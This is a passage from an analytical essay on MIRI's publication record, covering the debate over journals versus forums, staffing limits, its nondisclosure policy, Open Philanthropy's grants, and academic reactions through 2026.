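The argument resumed on LessWrong in June 2012, when Alyssa Vance called academic papers a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI because they take months or years to appear, hardly anyone reads them and academia selects for conformity. Muehlhauser agreed that the ideas did not advance through papers. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Anna Salamon, and he thought they had covered more than a 20-page paper could, because the four shared so much unwritten background.

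He replied that papers had other uses. Busy people use peer review as a filter, a good paper saves staff from explaining the same thing in person, and academic form pushes an author to be clear and to check what others have found. He later noticed that he had left original research off this list, and chose not to add it. He also had examples of readers whom papers had attracted, including Nick Beckstead, who had come to the subject through Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". Four years later, Beckstead was at Open Philanthropy, helping to assess MIRI's papers.

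Vance disagreed. She said that if researchers preferred conversation, that was evidence against papers. She added that most academics who dismissed the institute for lack of peer review would find another reason if it published. Another commenter objected that academics also work out their ideas in drafts and on discussion lists, and that publication then fixes one version so that everyone is discussing the same text.

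Muehlhauser's account fits what MIRI did later. Between 2014 and 2017, many results began in conversation or on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and then appeared in papers. But outsiders lacked the unwritten background that made his three-hour talk so productive. Soares had this problem in 2016, when he failed to convey many of his ideas to Open Philanthropy's program officer.

### Too few writers

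Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the most practical explanation in October 2014, in an exchange reproduced in *Tumblr on MIRI*. MIRI was short of staff, and Soares and Fallenstein were new and needed time to learn to publish. Bensinger considered Yudkowsky by far the best researcher on Friendly AI, but very slow at formal writing and inexperienced in academic style. He believed that MIRI had been paying a mathematics professor to tutor Yudkowsky, or had at least arranged the tutoring. MIRI wanted a full-time science writer to turn results into publishable papers, so that researchers did not have to split their time between research and writing.

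One of MIRI's results illustrates the difficulty of preparing work for publication. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own statements. Christiano and others claimed to have found a way around this using probabilities, and John Baez, a respected mathematics blogger, thought it might be interesting. Bensinger reported that Christiano was working on a publishable version but that it was "a really big endeavor". su3su2u1, the critic in the exchange, complained that the result had been left on MIRI's website as a rough draft, where it would not be cited.

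Soares gave a similar account in June 2015, answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum as So8res. He called writing capability "a huge bottleneck". Three researchers were producing results, writing them up and getting them published, while also running workshops, assessing possible recruits and attending conferences. He put hiring first and writing second. He expected about as many publications in 2015 as in 2014, with a small handful of refereed papers and a larger handful of reports, and more and better publications from 2016.

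The first forecast was too low, since MIRI's conference and workshop papers tripled in 2015. The second was only partly right, because the total rose again in 2016 but fewer of the papers were at archival conferences. In 2017 the total fell back to its 2014 level even though the team was much larger, so a small staff can explain only the low numbers at the start.

Writers were still scarce after the team had grown. In October 2016, MIRI's staff said on a forum that they were prioritizing recruits who could write well and quickly, and Soares was still helping with papers because he wrote fast. Asked whether MIRI had considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise the others, Soares replied that it had, but that he did not think supervision was a key bottleneck. Open Philanthropy's advisers had just reached a different view, estimating that a supervised graduate student would have produced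 substantially more than the work they reviewed.

The shortage also explains the number of papers better than it explains the choice of venue. MIRI had already written the 16 reports, working papers and notes on its list for these years, but none has since appeared in a more formal venue. A mathematician commenting under *Tumblr on MIRI* argued that cleaning a paper up for arXiv is most of the work of submitting it to a journal. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, said that by October 2016 its operations staff were formatting and submitting all its publications, so researchers did not have to do this.

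### Work between fields

Scott Alexander argued in 2014 that MIRI's earlier research on strategy had no suitable journal, because none covers what would happen in an intelligence explosion. That may have been true of much of that research, but journals and magazines accepted four of MIRI's non-mathematical pieces that year. By the end of 2017 they had accepted none of its mathematics, even though many journals cover logic and game theory.

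Journals' attitudes to MIRI's subject may have been part of the reason. Soares reported in 2015 that journals had rejected several MIRI papers over their "weird AI motivation". He did not name the papers or journals, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or whether the referees had other complaints. He thought the problem was fading because, within the past year, people had stopped seeing alignment research as "fairly kooky". Conferences were willing to overlook or even welcome this motivation. Fallenstein and Kumar's ITP paper opened with a system that rewrites itself, and UAI accepted a paper about AI systems that might resist interruption.

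Soares clarified his position in a question session in October 2016 (MIRI, 2016). A reader had heard that MIRI's work often did not fit standard journals because MIRI was free of a university's incentives. The reader asked whether there were no journals for such work, or whether MIRI more readily discarded ideas that were interesting but less useful. Soares answered that the reader had probably either misunderstood his arguments or heard someone else make an argument that he disagreed with.

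His own explanation was that MIRI deliberately chose research it thought academia and industry were unlikely to do, and that it approached problems from a very different angle than the communities closest to them. His example was decision theory, where MIRI asked how to program a robot to solve a problem reliably, while philosophers usually asked which choice seems reasonable to the person making it. He did not claim that there were no suitable journals, or that MIRI's freedom from academic incentives made its work unpublishable.

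It is plausible that few people were qualified to referee MIRI's papers, since few worked on the same problems. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for the ITP paper. But that paper had already passed review at a specialist meeting, and six other conferences accepted work from MIRI's list between 2014 and 2017.

MIRI's unfamiliar approach made its papers harder to write for referees, but it did not rule out acceptance. The referee of the functional decision theory paper accepted the question about robots and objected to the paper's clarity and scholarship, problems that authors could reduce. "Cheating Death in Damascus," a paper on the same theory, later appeared in a leading journal.

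### "Publish or perish"

Academics need publications to get and keep jobs, and MIRI did not want its researchers under the same pressure. In 2016 Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, asked how it planned to gain esteem and citations from academia. Bensinger replied in a comment on MIRI's fundraising post that a nonprofit could do work that suited neither industry's profit motive nor academia's "publish-or-perish incentives". He wrote that recreating those incentives from scratch would make no sense, because MIRI would then be better off at a university.

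Bensinger expected MIRI to publish more in venues like UAI, and he hoped that logical induction would be useful both as research and as a way to attract academic collaborators. Vanessa Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors" seemed to him valuable as research but not very useful for building relationships, though MIRI might still revise it for publication. He was sorting papers by whether publishing them would attract academics, much as Muehlhauser had in 2012.

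Some of MIRI's supporters went further and argued, according to *Tumblr on MIRI*, that academics who are judged by papers learn to produce papers instead of progress, and that MIRI had enough outside support to avoid this. Alexander had some sympathy for them. He wrote that his own psychiatric study would have taken about two hours without the weeks of ethics forms, compulsory courses and office politics over co-authorship. But the mathematician who had commented on arXiv pointed out that his field has few of these burdens. Mathematicians have to choose a journal and wait a long time for its answer, but the hard part is writing the paper.

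Lewis thought the argument from incentives missed the point of publishing. He replied that even if MIRI was unusually good at finding "non-standard formal insights", outsiders couldn't judge their value until MIRI used them to produce good papers, earn academic esteem or work with industry. This was probably also the only way the insights could have any effect, he added. Other critics have since distinguished between publishing as much as possible and publishing at least some papers in leading journals. MIRI could have aimed for the second without taking on the incentives it disliked.

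Freedom from career pressure probably reduced the number of journal papers, because resubmitting a rejected paper is easier to justify when a job depends on publishing it. Rejection is routine in philosophy, and academics usually respond by sending the paper somewhere else. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described a paper that five journals had rejected, some of them less prestigious than the one that finally took it. The paper had already been through a prestigious conference, and one of its authors had a doctorate, but getting it into print still took years.

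MIRI's researchers had less reason to persist with journals because their salaries did not depend on publication. Muehlhauser had explained in 2012 that the institute would not bother with a journal that wanted 30 hours of revisions the institute thought did not improve the paper. This was a sensible use of the researchers' time, but it also meant that a rejected paper could easily stay on arXiv or MIRI's website, where people who already wanted to read its main arguments could find them.

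Expecting human-level AI very soon is a more recent reason for self-publishing, and it does not fit MIRI in this period. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers came to train, fund and publish largely outside academia. It quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, as saying that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Soares did not expect it that soon. In 2015 he gave a 90% range of roughly 5 to 80 years, assuming no global catastrophe, which was long enough to publish even in a slow journal.

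### Ideas that look too simple

In an email before the 2016 review, Yudkowsky explained that he thought the ideas that eventually made AI safe would look obvious in hindsight. Referees who reward difficulty would undervalue such work, which he considered the most important, so he had reason to expect little from them however well MIRI wrote.

Some of MIRI's reviewers judged papers partly by how long a competent student would need to reproduce them. That standard measures the work of proving a result once someone has stated it, but can miss the work of finding the right question. Soares defended "Asymptotic Convergence", whose proof took less than a week, on these grounds. But the paper's reviewers also found gaps in the proof and a mistake about earlier research, and those faults were unrelated to its simplicity.

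The accepted papers give only limited support to Yudkowsky's view. A AAAI workshop accepted "Quantilizers", whose safety guarantee takes a few lines to prove. UAI, which told its referees to value novelty, accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents", which depends on a small difference between two standard learning algorithms that is easy to see once someone points it out.

Logical induction is harder to classify. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view could point to its one-sentence criterion as the simple core, but MIRI needed long proofs to show that an algorithm could meet it.

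### What MIRI lost by leaving work unrefereed

Ilya Shpitser, the computer scientist who called unfinished write-ups "half-baked", also wrote in the comments under *Tumblr on MIRI* that an argument is a potentially promising idea, not a proof, until someone has written it up formally.

A research mathematician who commented as Jadagul agreed. He thought formal publication was important but not critical, while a full written proof was essential, since a "surprising and sad number of proofs disintegrate" between the sketch and the finished document. He thought MIRI should be held to a higher standard than most mathematicians. MIRI wanted theorems because, it argued, nobody could trust intuition about whether an advanced AI was safe. That belief also gave it a particular reason to write its proofs out carefully.

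Another commenter, Douglas Knight, doubted that authors found many errors this way. In his experience, capable people's results did not turn out to be wrong during writing, and errors emerged when outsiders tried to understand the proof. He and Jadagul drew different lessons from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and his colleague Nicholas Katz found a gap by asking questions about the manuscript. Wiles needed about a year and a half to repair it. Jadagul thought this showed the importance of a manuscript, while Knight thought it showed the importance of an outside reader.

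MIRI's own experience supports Knight on this point. "Asymptotic Convergence" still had gaps after a full write-up, and an outside specialist found them. MIRI had its own checking process, and Soares said in October 2016 that people outside the organisation often checked its proofs, mathematics and citations. Whatever checking that paper received had missed the gaps. Shpitser's objection still applies to results that MIRI left as forum posts, though, because an outsider needs a complete text to check.

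Avoiding journals also made it easier to overlook what other people had written. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for giving an AI good goals, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", as an example. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, when the diamond is actually in box B. He introduced the word "volition" for the sense in which the person really wants box B.

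Philosophers already had a large literature on what people would want if they were fully informed. They would say that someone who wants box A because they wrongly think it holds a diamond wants the diamond as an end and is mistaken about the means. Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting such mistakes and for changes in what a person ultimately values, which philosophers keep separate for good reason. A referee would have asked him to distinguish the two and explain why he needed new terms. Yudkowsky's proposal cited nobody, as Muehlhauser pointed out in 2012.

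Reviewers found similar problems more than a decade later. "Asymptotic Convergence" had misdescribed earlier work, and the functional decision theory paper had left some out. Both papers had far more references than the 2004 proposal, so MIRI's scholarship had improved. But specialists could still quickly find omitted work, some of which would have affected how the authors presented what was new.

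Publication would not have removed every error. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" in conference proceedings. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's. The comparison was wrong because they had mistaken a column in their spreadsheet for one that separated expert from non-expert predictions. MIRI noted the error in 2017.

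A referee who read only the paper could hardly have seen the mistake, because it was in the data. Armstrong and Sotala had made their data public, so others later found the mistake. For work of this kind, releasing the spreadsheet was a better safeguard than review of the text alone, though a specialist referee was better for checking a theorem about delayed feedback.

### Keeping research private

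All these explanations concern how much effort it took to satisfy referees or how useful it was. MIRI could act on any of them and still put its work online for everyone. A different concern was that some research might be dangerous to share, because a better understanding of how machines reason could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

Wei Dai, who had first proposed updateless decision theory, raised this with Soares in June 2015. Soares conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI sooner, but he thought the tradeoff was worth it. He would rather have ten years until advanced AI, with systems built on a decade of solid theory, than twenty years, with systems built from 19 years of hacks and one year of patches. MIRI published "Logical Induction", a paper on logical uncertainty, in 2016.

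By October 2016, MIRI's staff were discussing limits on what to publish. In a session with readers that month, Bourgon said that designs for safe AI might also show people how to build unsafe AI, in which case MIRI would have to be more careful with them. But he thought that sharing ideas early could draw other researchers towards safety. In 2017 MIRI kept some of its new research private, at first as a temporary measure.

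In November 2018 Soares announced a policy that most new results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that they would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release them. His main concern was that the research might speed up the development of dangerous AI. He also thought researchers were holding back from promising ideas because they worried about where those ideas might lead, and could think more freely if they did not have to plan for publication. He mentioned that the policy would save time and attention, but did not consider that a major reason on its own.

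The policy may help explain why MIRI published so little in 2017, when it was already moving in this direction, but it does not explain the unrefereed reports, preprints and forum posts from the previous three years, which MIRI made freely available online.

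## How did the publication record affect MIRI's credibility?

MIRI's thin journal record gave outsiders a reason to doubt it, and at least one academic publicly objected to a large grant on that basis. MIRI's income still rose every year from 2014 to 2017, and Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI after one expert praised the work on logical induction. When AI researchers dismissed MIRI's concerns, Open Philanthropy blamed the way MIRI communicated rather than a lack of papers.

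### The 2016 fundraiser

MIRI opened its 2016 fundraiser on 16 September, ten days after it announced Open Philanthropy's critical review and $500,000 grant. It hoped to raise at least $750,000 by the end of October, but with four days left it had about $384,000. Donations picked up in the last week, and MIRI (2016) reported a final total of $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the target.

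Gregory Lewis, the critic of MIRI's research record, suspected that the review had discouraged donors. He thought some might have read it as an argument against expanding MIRI, and others might have lost enthusiasm after a large, respected organisation looked closely and came away with mixed feelings. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, worried instead that donors might think Open Philanthropy would fund MIRI from then on, or that it wanted them to give less.

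MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) offers a more mundane explanation. In earlier years MIRI had run one fundraiser in summer and another in winter, but in 2016 it replaced both with a single one in autumn. Its best guess was that many donors were waiting until the end of the year to give, as they usually did, though its donor records supported this only weakly at the time.

Later figures fit MIRI's guess fairly well. MIRI reached $750,000 by 22 December. According to its *2017 in review* (2018), it raised about $3.4 million in 2017 excluding cryptocurrency, one and a half times its 2016 total. The 2016 total was therefore about $2.25 million, or $1.75 million without Open Philanthropy's grant, slightly more than MIRI's 2015 income of about $1.6 million. Other donors thus kept supporting MIRI, though they might have given more if Open Philanthropy's review had been more favorable.

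Some people read the review and still donated to MIRI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had objected to the comparison with a graduate student, donated for the first time that winter. He had read only a fraction of MIRI's papers and relied partly on conversations with its researchers over about three years. They had repeatedly failed to convince him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. He took this as evidence that they could be right about things they could not yet explain. He also thought safety research close to machine learning was short of people rather than money, whereas MIRI had candidates to hire and had just missed its fundraising target.

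Cotton-Barratt still thought MIRI's researchers put too little effort into explaining the foundations of their work, and sometimes wrote to persuade readers when they should have been showing where the work might not apply. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, agreed that researchers should try to explain their existing work. She was warier of choosing research because it would be easy to explain, since the most valuable ideas might take years to become clear.

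### One expert's opinion

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, and had written that it would then probably need a stronger case for the research, impressive results in machine learning or some other new achievement.

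Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for acting sooner. The first was "a very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field, was interested in AI safety and was rated outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone with such credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second was that it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so a large one to MIRI was less likely to look like a special endorsement.

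Open Philanthropy wrote that one review would not usually lead it to make such a grant, and that its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical of the research. The review strengthened the case for the more modest claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant also depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half of its budget elsewhere.

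Publication venue had no visible effect on the decision. Open Philanthropy did not mention that a short version of the work had passed review at a conference that year. It relied on an expert reader, as a journal would have, but chose the reader itself and kept the reasoning private. The larger grant did not result from more mainstream work either. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had hoped that MIRI's machine learning agenda might turn out better than its theory, but MIRI scaled back that agenda during 2017 because progress seemed harder and the researchers working on it left.

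The grant also settled a bet. In autumn 2016 Lewis had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. Carl Shulman, who had co-written several papers on MIRI's list, took the other side. The loser was to pay a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis called himself "wiser, albeit poorer" and accepted that MIRI was probably doing better than he had thought.

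Lewis had said in 2016 that further explanations from MIRI would not change his mind. A leading researcher's praise was closer to the outside esteem he had asked for. But the bet's outcome depended on Open Philanthropy's opinion, which relied heavily on that same researcher, so it was not a second independent judgement of the work.

### Giving while research went private

MIRI raised $5,849,500 in 2017, far more than in any previous year, even though it began keeping more of its research private that year. This suggests that donors did not care mainly about published results. About 42% of the money came in cryptocurrency, whose price had soared, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and about $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Excluding cryptocurrency and $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy, MIRI raised about $2.1 million, roughly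 a fifth more than the comparable figure for 2016. The number of contributors rose by 38% to 745.

The end of 2018 is a better test, because MIRI had just announced that it would keep most new results to itself. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the December 2017 drive raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, 66% of it in cryptocurrency. *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that the next year's drive raised $951,817 from 348 donors, about 6% of it from holders of cryptocurrency. Excluding these cryptocurrency-related gifts, donations came to about $850,000 in the first drive and $895,000 in the second. Several matching schemes helped the 2018 drive, so the small increase means little, but secrecy does not seem to have driven many donors away.

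MIRI's lack of disclosure drove away at least one donor, who published a long review of AI safety organisations each year and had supported MIRI for many years. The donor stopped giving in December 2018, partly also because of MIRI's large budget and reserves. The donor did not want to push researchers into releasing dangerous ideas to get funding, but argued that an organisation might also keep quiet because it had failed to produce anything, and that charlatans could easily exploit donors who accepted "trust me" as an answer. The donor suggested that large funders could read the private research and vouch for it.

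In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw much the same strengths and weaknesses in MIRI as before. It reported another grant, of $7,703,750, in 2020. MIRI could evidently raise money from people who already had other reasons to trust it, even without a strong publication record or much new published work.

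### A philosopher's objection

In 2018 a philosopher of science who studied how funders choose research projects, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Dunja, asked why MIRI had received the 2017 grant. She compared the $3.75 million with a starting grant from the European Research Council, one of Europe's most prestigious awards for younger scientists, which was worth about €1.5 million. She said the European grant was enough for a team of five over five years, which works out to €300,000 a year, compared with $1.25 million a year for MIRI.

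She found the justification thin because it was based on one anonymous reviewer's opinion of a paper that had been online for two years without being published in a journal. When she asked Open Philanthropy for its criteria, it replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She had also written to MIRI about its publications and received no answer.

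Dunja was right that MIRI had published no journal articles since 2015. She first wrote that it had no papers in prestigious conference proceedings either, then corrected herself. Lewis, though also a critic, pointed her to the two papers at UAI and the one at TARK and explained that computer scientists often value conferences above journals. She replied that a few papers in two or three years was still poor for an effective research group. She added that AI groups with much smaller grants did better, but gave no figures.

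Her main complaint was about method. She wanted funders to publish the questions they hoped to answer, invite proposals and have a panel of experts compare them. The winners would get funding for a limited period, with more if they made progress. A single reviewer might be biased or overlook something, and a funder that considered only one applicant could not know whether another group would do the work better.

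The commenter Benito answered that this would make sense in an established field, but that Open Philanthropy was trying to build a new one. Open Philanthropy had come to believe that no group of experts was qualified to forecast the arrival of human-level AI, because machine learning researchers were better at judging what would be practical soon. AI safety researchers had not agreed on how to state their problems precisely. He expected that if a funder advertised a large sum for such work, existing teams would relabel what they were already doing.

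Dunja replied that experts can judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before anyone knows whether it is right. Her example was Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Many scientists rejected his theory, which had serious problems, and he was far too confident about it. But it suggested clear lines of research, and she argued that his contemporaries had enough information to see that it deserved further work. MIRI's methods came from decision theory and machine learning, so specialists in those fields could assess them in the same way. She added that if novelty excused a project from such assessment, cranks could use the same excuse.

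Her answer is convincing on technical quality. Open Philanthropy had found outside academics to review MIRI's work in 2016, and could have asked several such people to read "Logical Induction". Her answer is weaker on whether the research would make AI safer, since even Open Philanthropy's advisers, who knew both AI and the arguments about risk, disagreed about that.

A panel might also have turned MIRI down. Open Philanthropy's advisers were sceptical on balance, but it made the grant because it was willing to support unlikely ideas that would matter greatly if they worked. Benito saw this as a strength, since a committee tends to favour decisions it can easily defend. Dunja thought even a risky project should have to meet stated criteria.

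Another commenter agreed with Open Philanthropy's general approach but objected to its secrecy, noting that it had explained the $500,000 grant at length and the much larger one in a few paragraphs. Benito thought the first explanation still covered most of the reasons. He may be right, but the main new reason was the expert's review, which outsiders could not examine. If a journal had accepted the full paper, readers in Dunja's position would have had an independent judgement, even without knowing who the referees were.

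Another academic, who worked outside AI and decision theory, had a better impression of MIRI. They wrote in 2016 that respect for it was "steadily rising in academia", and reported hearing praise from people they might not have expected to know of it. This is only one person's impression, but it shows that not all academics shared Dunja's view.

### AI researchers

In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem of giving AI the right values, and that others had become reluctant to work on AI safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It did not estimate how many researchers had become dismissive or reluctant. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff, but gave no examples.

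Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's limited contact with academia as a separate problem. It thought safety research would go better alongside the latest machine learning, and only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience with it. Open Philanthropy did not claim that a shortage of papers had put AI researchers off, but the two problems may have been connected. Someone who first encountered MIRI through its blog posts would have seen more of the style Open Philanthropy disliked than someone who first read a conference paper.

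Some AI researchers agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could be dangerous. In autumn 2016 Soares listed several who had voiced concern, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton of Google Brain. Their concern did not mean they endorsed MIRI's mathematical work.

Joint papers are better evidence of interest in the research, because a co-author has to spend time on it. Jan Leike, Ramana Kumar and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau worked with MIRI's staff or associates on papers that referees received favorably. MIRI attracted these collaborators without a long publication record, and they helped it build one.

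Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had several connections with MIRI. An undated MIRI team page lists him as an adviser, along with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. An adviser may do little work, but Russell and MIRI also exchanged some ideas. Ryan Carey's 2017 paper for MIRI criticised a framework from Russell's group in which an AI learns what people want by working with them, and Russell later wrote with Andrew Critch about programs that read each other's code.

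University philosophers later worked on the shutdown problem, which MIRI had presented only at a workshop. Their work shows that a well-stated problem can attract further research even when it is presented at a modest venue, but it is better evidence of how philosophers respond to such problems than of how people who build AI systems do.

However, Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it had previously found no comparably distinguished researcher who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had good contacts in machine learning and had looked hard. Most likely, a fair number of AI researchers took MIRI's worries seriously, but few were excited by its theorems. More journal papers would have made the theorems easier to find and trust, but no more relevant to the systems these researchers were building.

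### Publishing in 2025 and 2026

MIRI still publishes mostly without peer review. Its publication list has five arXiv preprints and two of MIRI's own technical reports for 2024 and 2025, and nothing for 2022 or 2023. One exception was a peer-reviewed 2018 paper by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, formerly called NIPS. The recent papers are about policy, such as how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development. Officials are less likely than mathematicians to care whether a report has been peer reviewed, and may need it before a journal could publish it.

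Many other AI safety researchers prefer to publish online. *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, urges them to make their work accessible to academics. One commenter, who had moved from neuroscience, replied that the forum was "far superior to a journal". The commenter said that waiting for referees slowed the exchange of ideas, and that experts discussed journal articles in private while forum comments were open to everyone. Another alignment researcher argued that preparing work for a machine learning conference could halve the time left for research, and that emailing relevant scientists was a better way to reach them.

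Others thought this reasoning overlooked what the public gains from refereed papers. Someone who wrote for both journals and forums said that the burden of publishing falls on the author, while most of the benefit goes to people who can then build on the work. Authors who stay on a forum may also believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly tell them that the work had already been done. This commenter recommended posting to arXiv first, then submitting to a journal for the feedback and deciding later whether to finish the process.

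Submitting to journals can be discouraging even for an established academic. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* (2025), economics professor Jakub Growiec describes trying to publish a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on the economics of human extinction from AI. Audiences at conferences and seminars had received it well, but editors at seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One was *Futures*, which describes itself as a journal for the study of futures and foresight. Its editors found the results potentially interesting but outside the journal's scope.

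An eighth journal rejected the paper after both referees complained that its probabilities of catastrophe lacked factual support. Growiec replied that no such data could exist unless humanity had already gone extinct. His central argument also did not depend on a particular probability, because in most of the cases he and Prettner examined, even a very small chance of extinction justified spending more on prevention. One referee also wanted practical steps for achieving "correctability", but nobody yet knew what those steps would be. The paper's term was "corrigibility", which had been the subject of MIRI's workshop paper ten years earlier.

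A third objection was that the paper treated an AI takeover as irreversible. Growiec answered with a joke about film heroes saving the world, but referees ordinarily question a model's strongest assumption. He and Prettner could have defended the assumption or shown what would change without it.

Growiec thought that journals preferred empirical studies, which in AI are out of date before publication, and that the idea of extinction frightened editors. In a separate comment, Growiec said that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups" and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Soares made a similar complaint about journals in 2015. Growiec's account is better documented because Growiec names a journal and quotes referees. But it concerns only one paper, and desk rejections rarely reveal whether editors objected to the topic or the quality.

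A commenter on Growiec's post had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish on surviving a nuclear winter. Growiec still defended peer review as better than posting papers with no outside check or publishing in edited books, whose authors often choose their own reviewers. Readers of the post discussed founding a *Journal of Transformative AI*, which would have to be listed in the main citation indexes before most academics could justify publishing in it.
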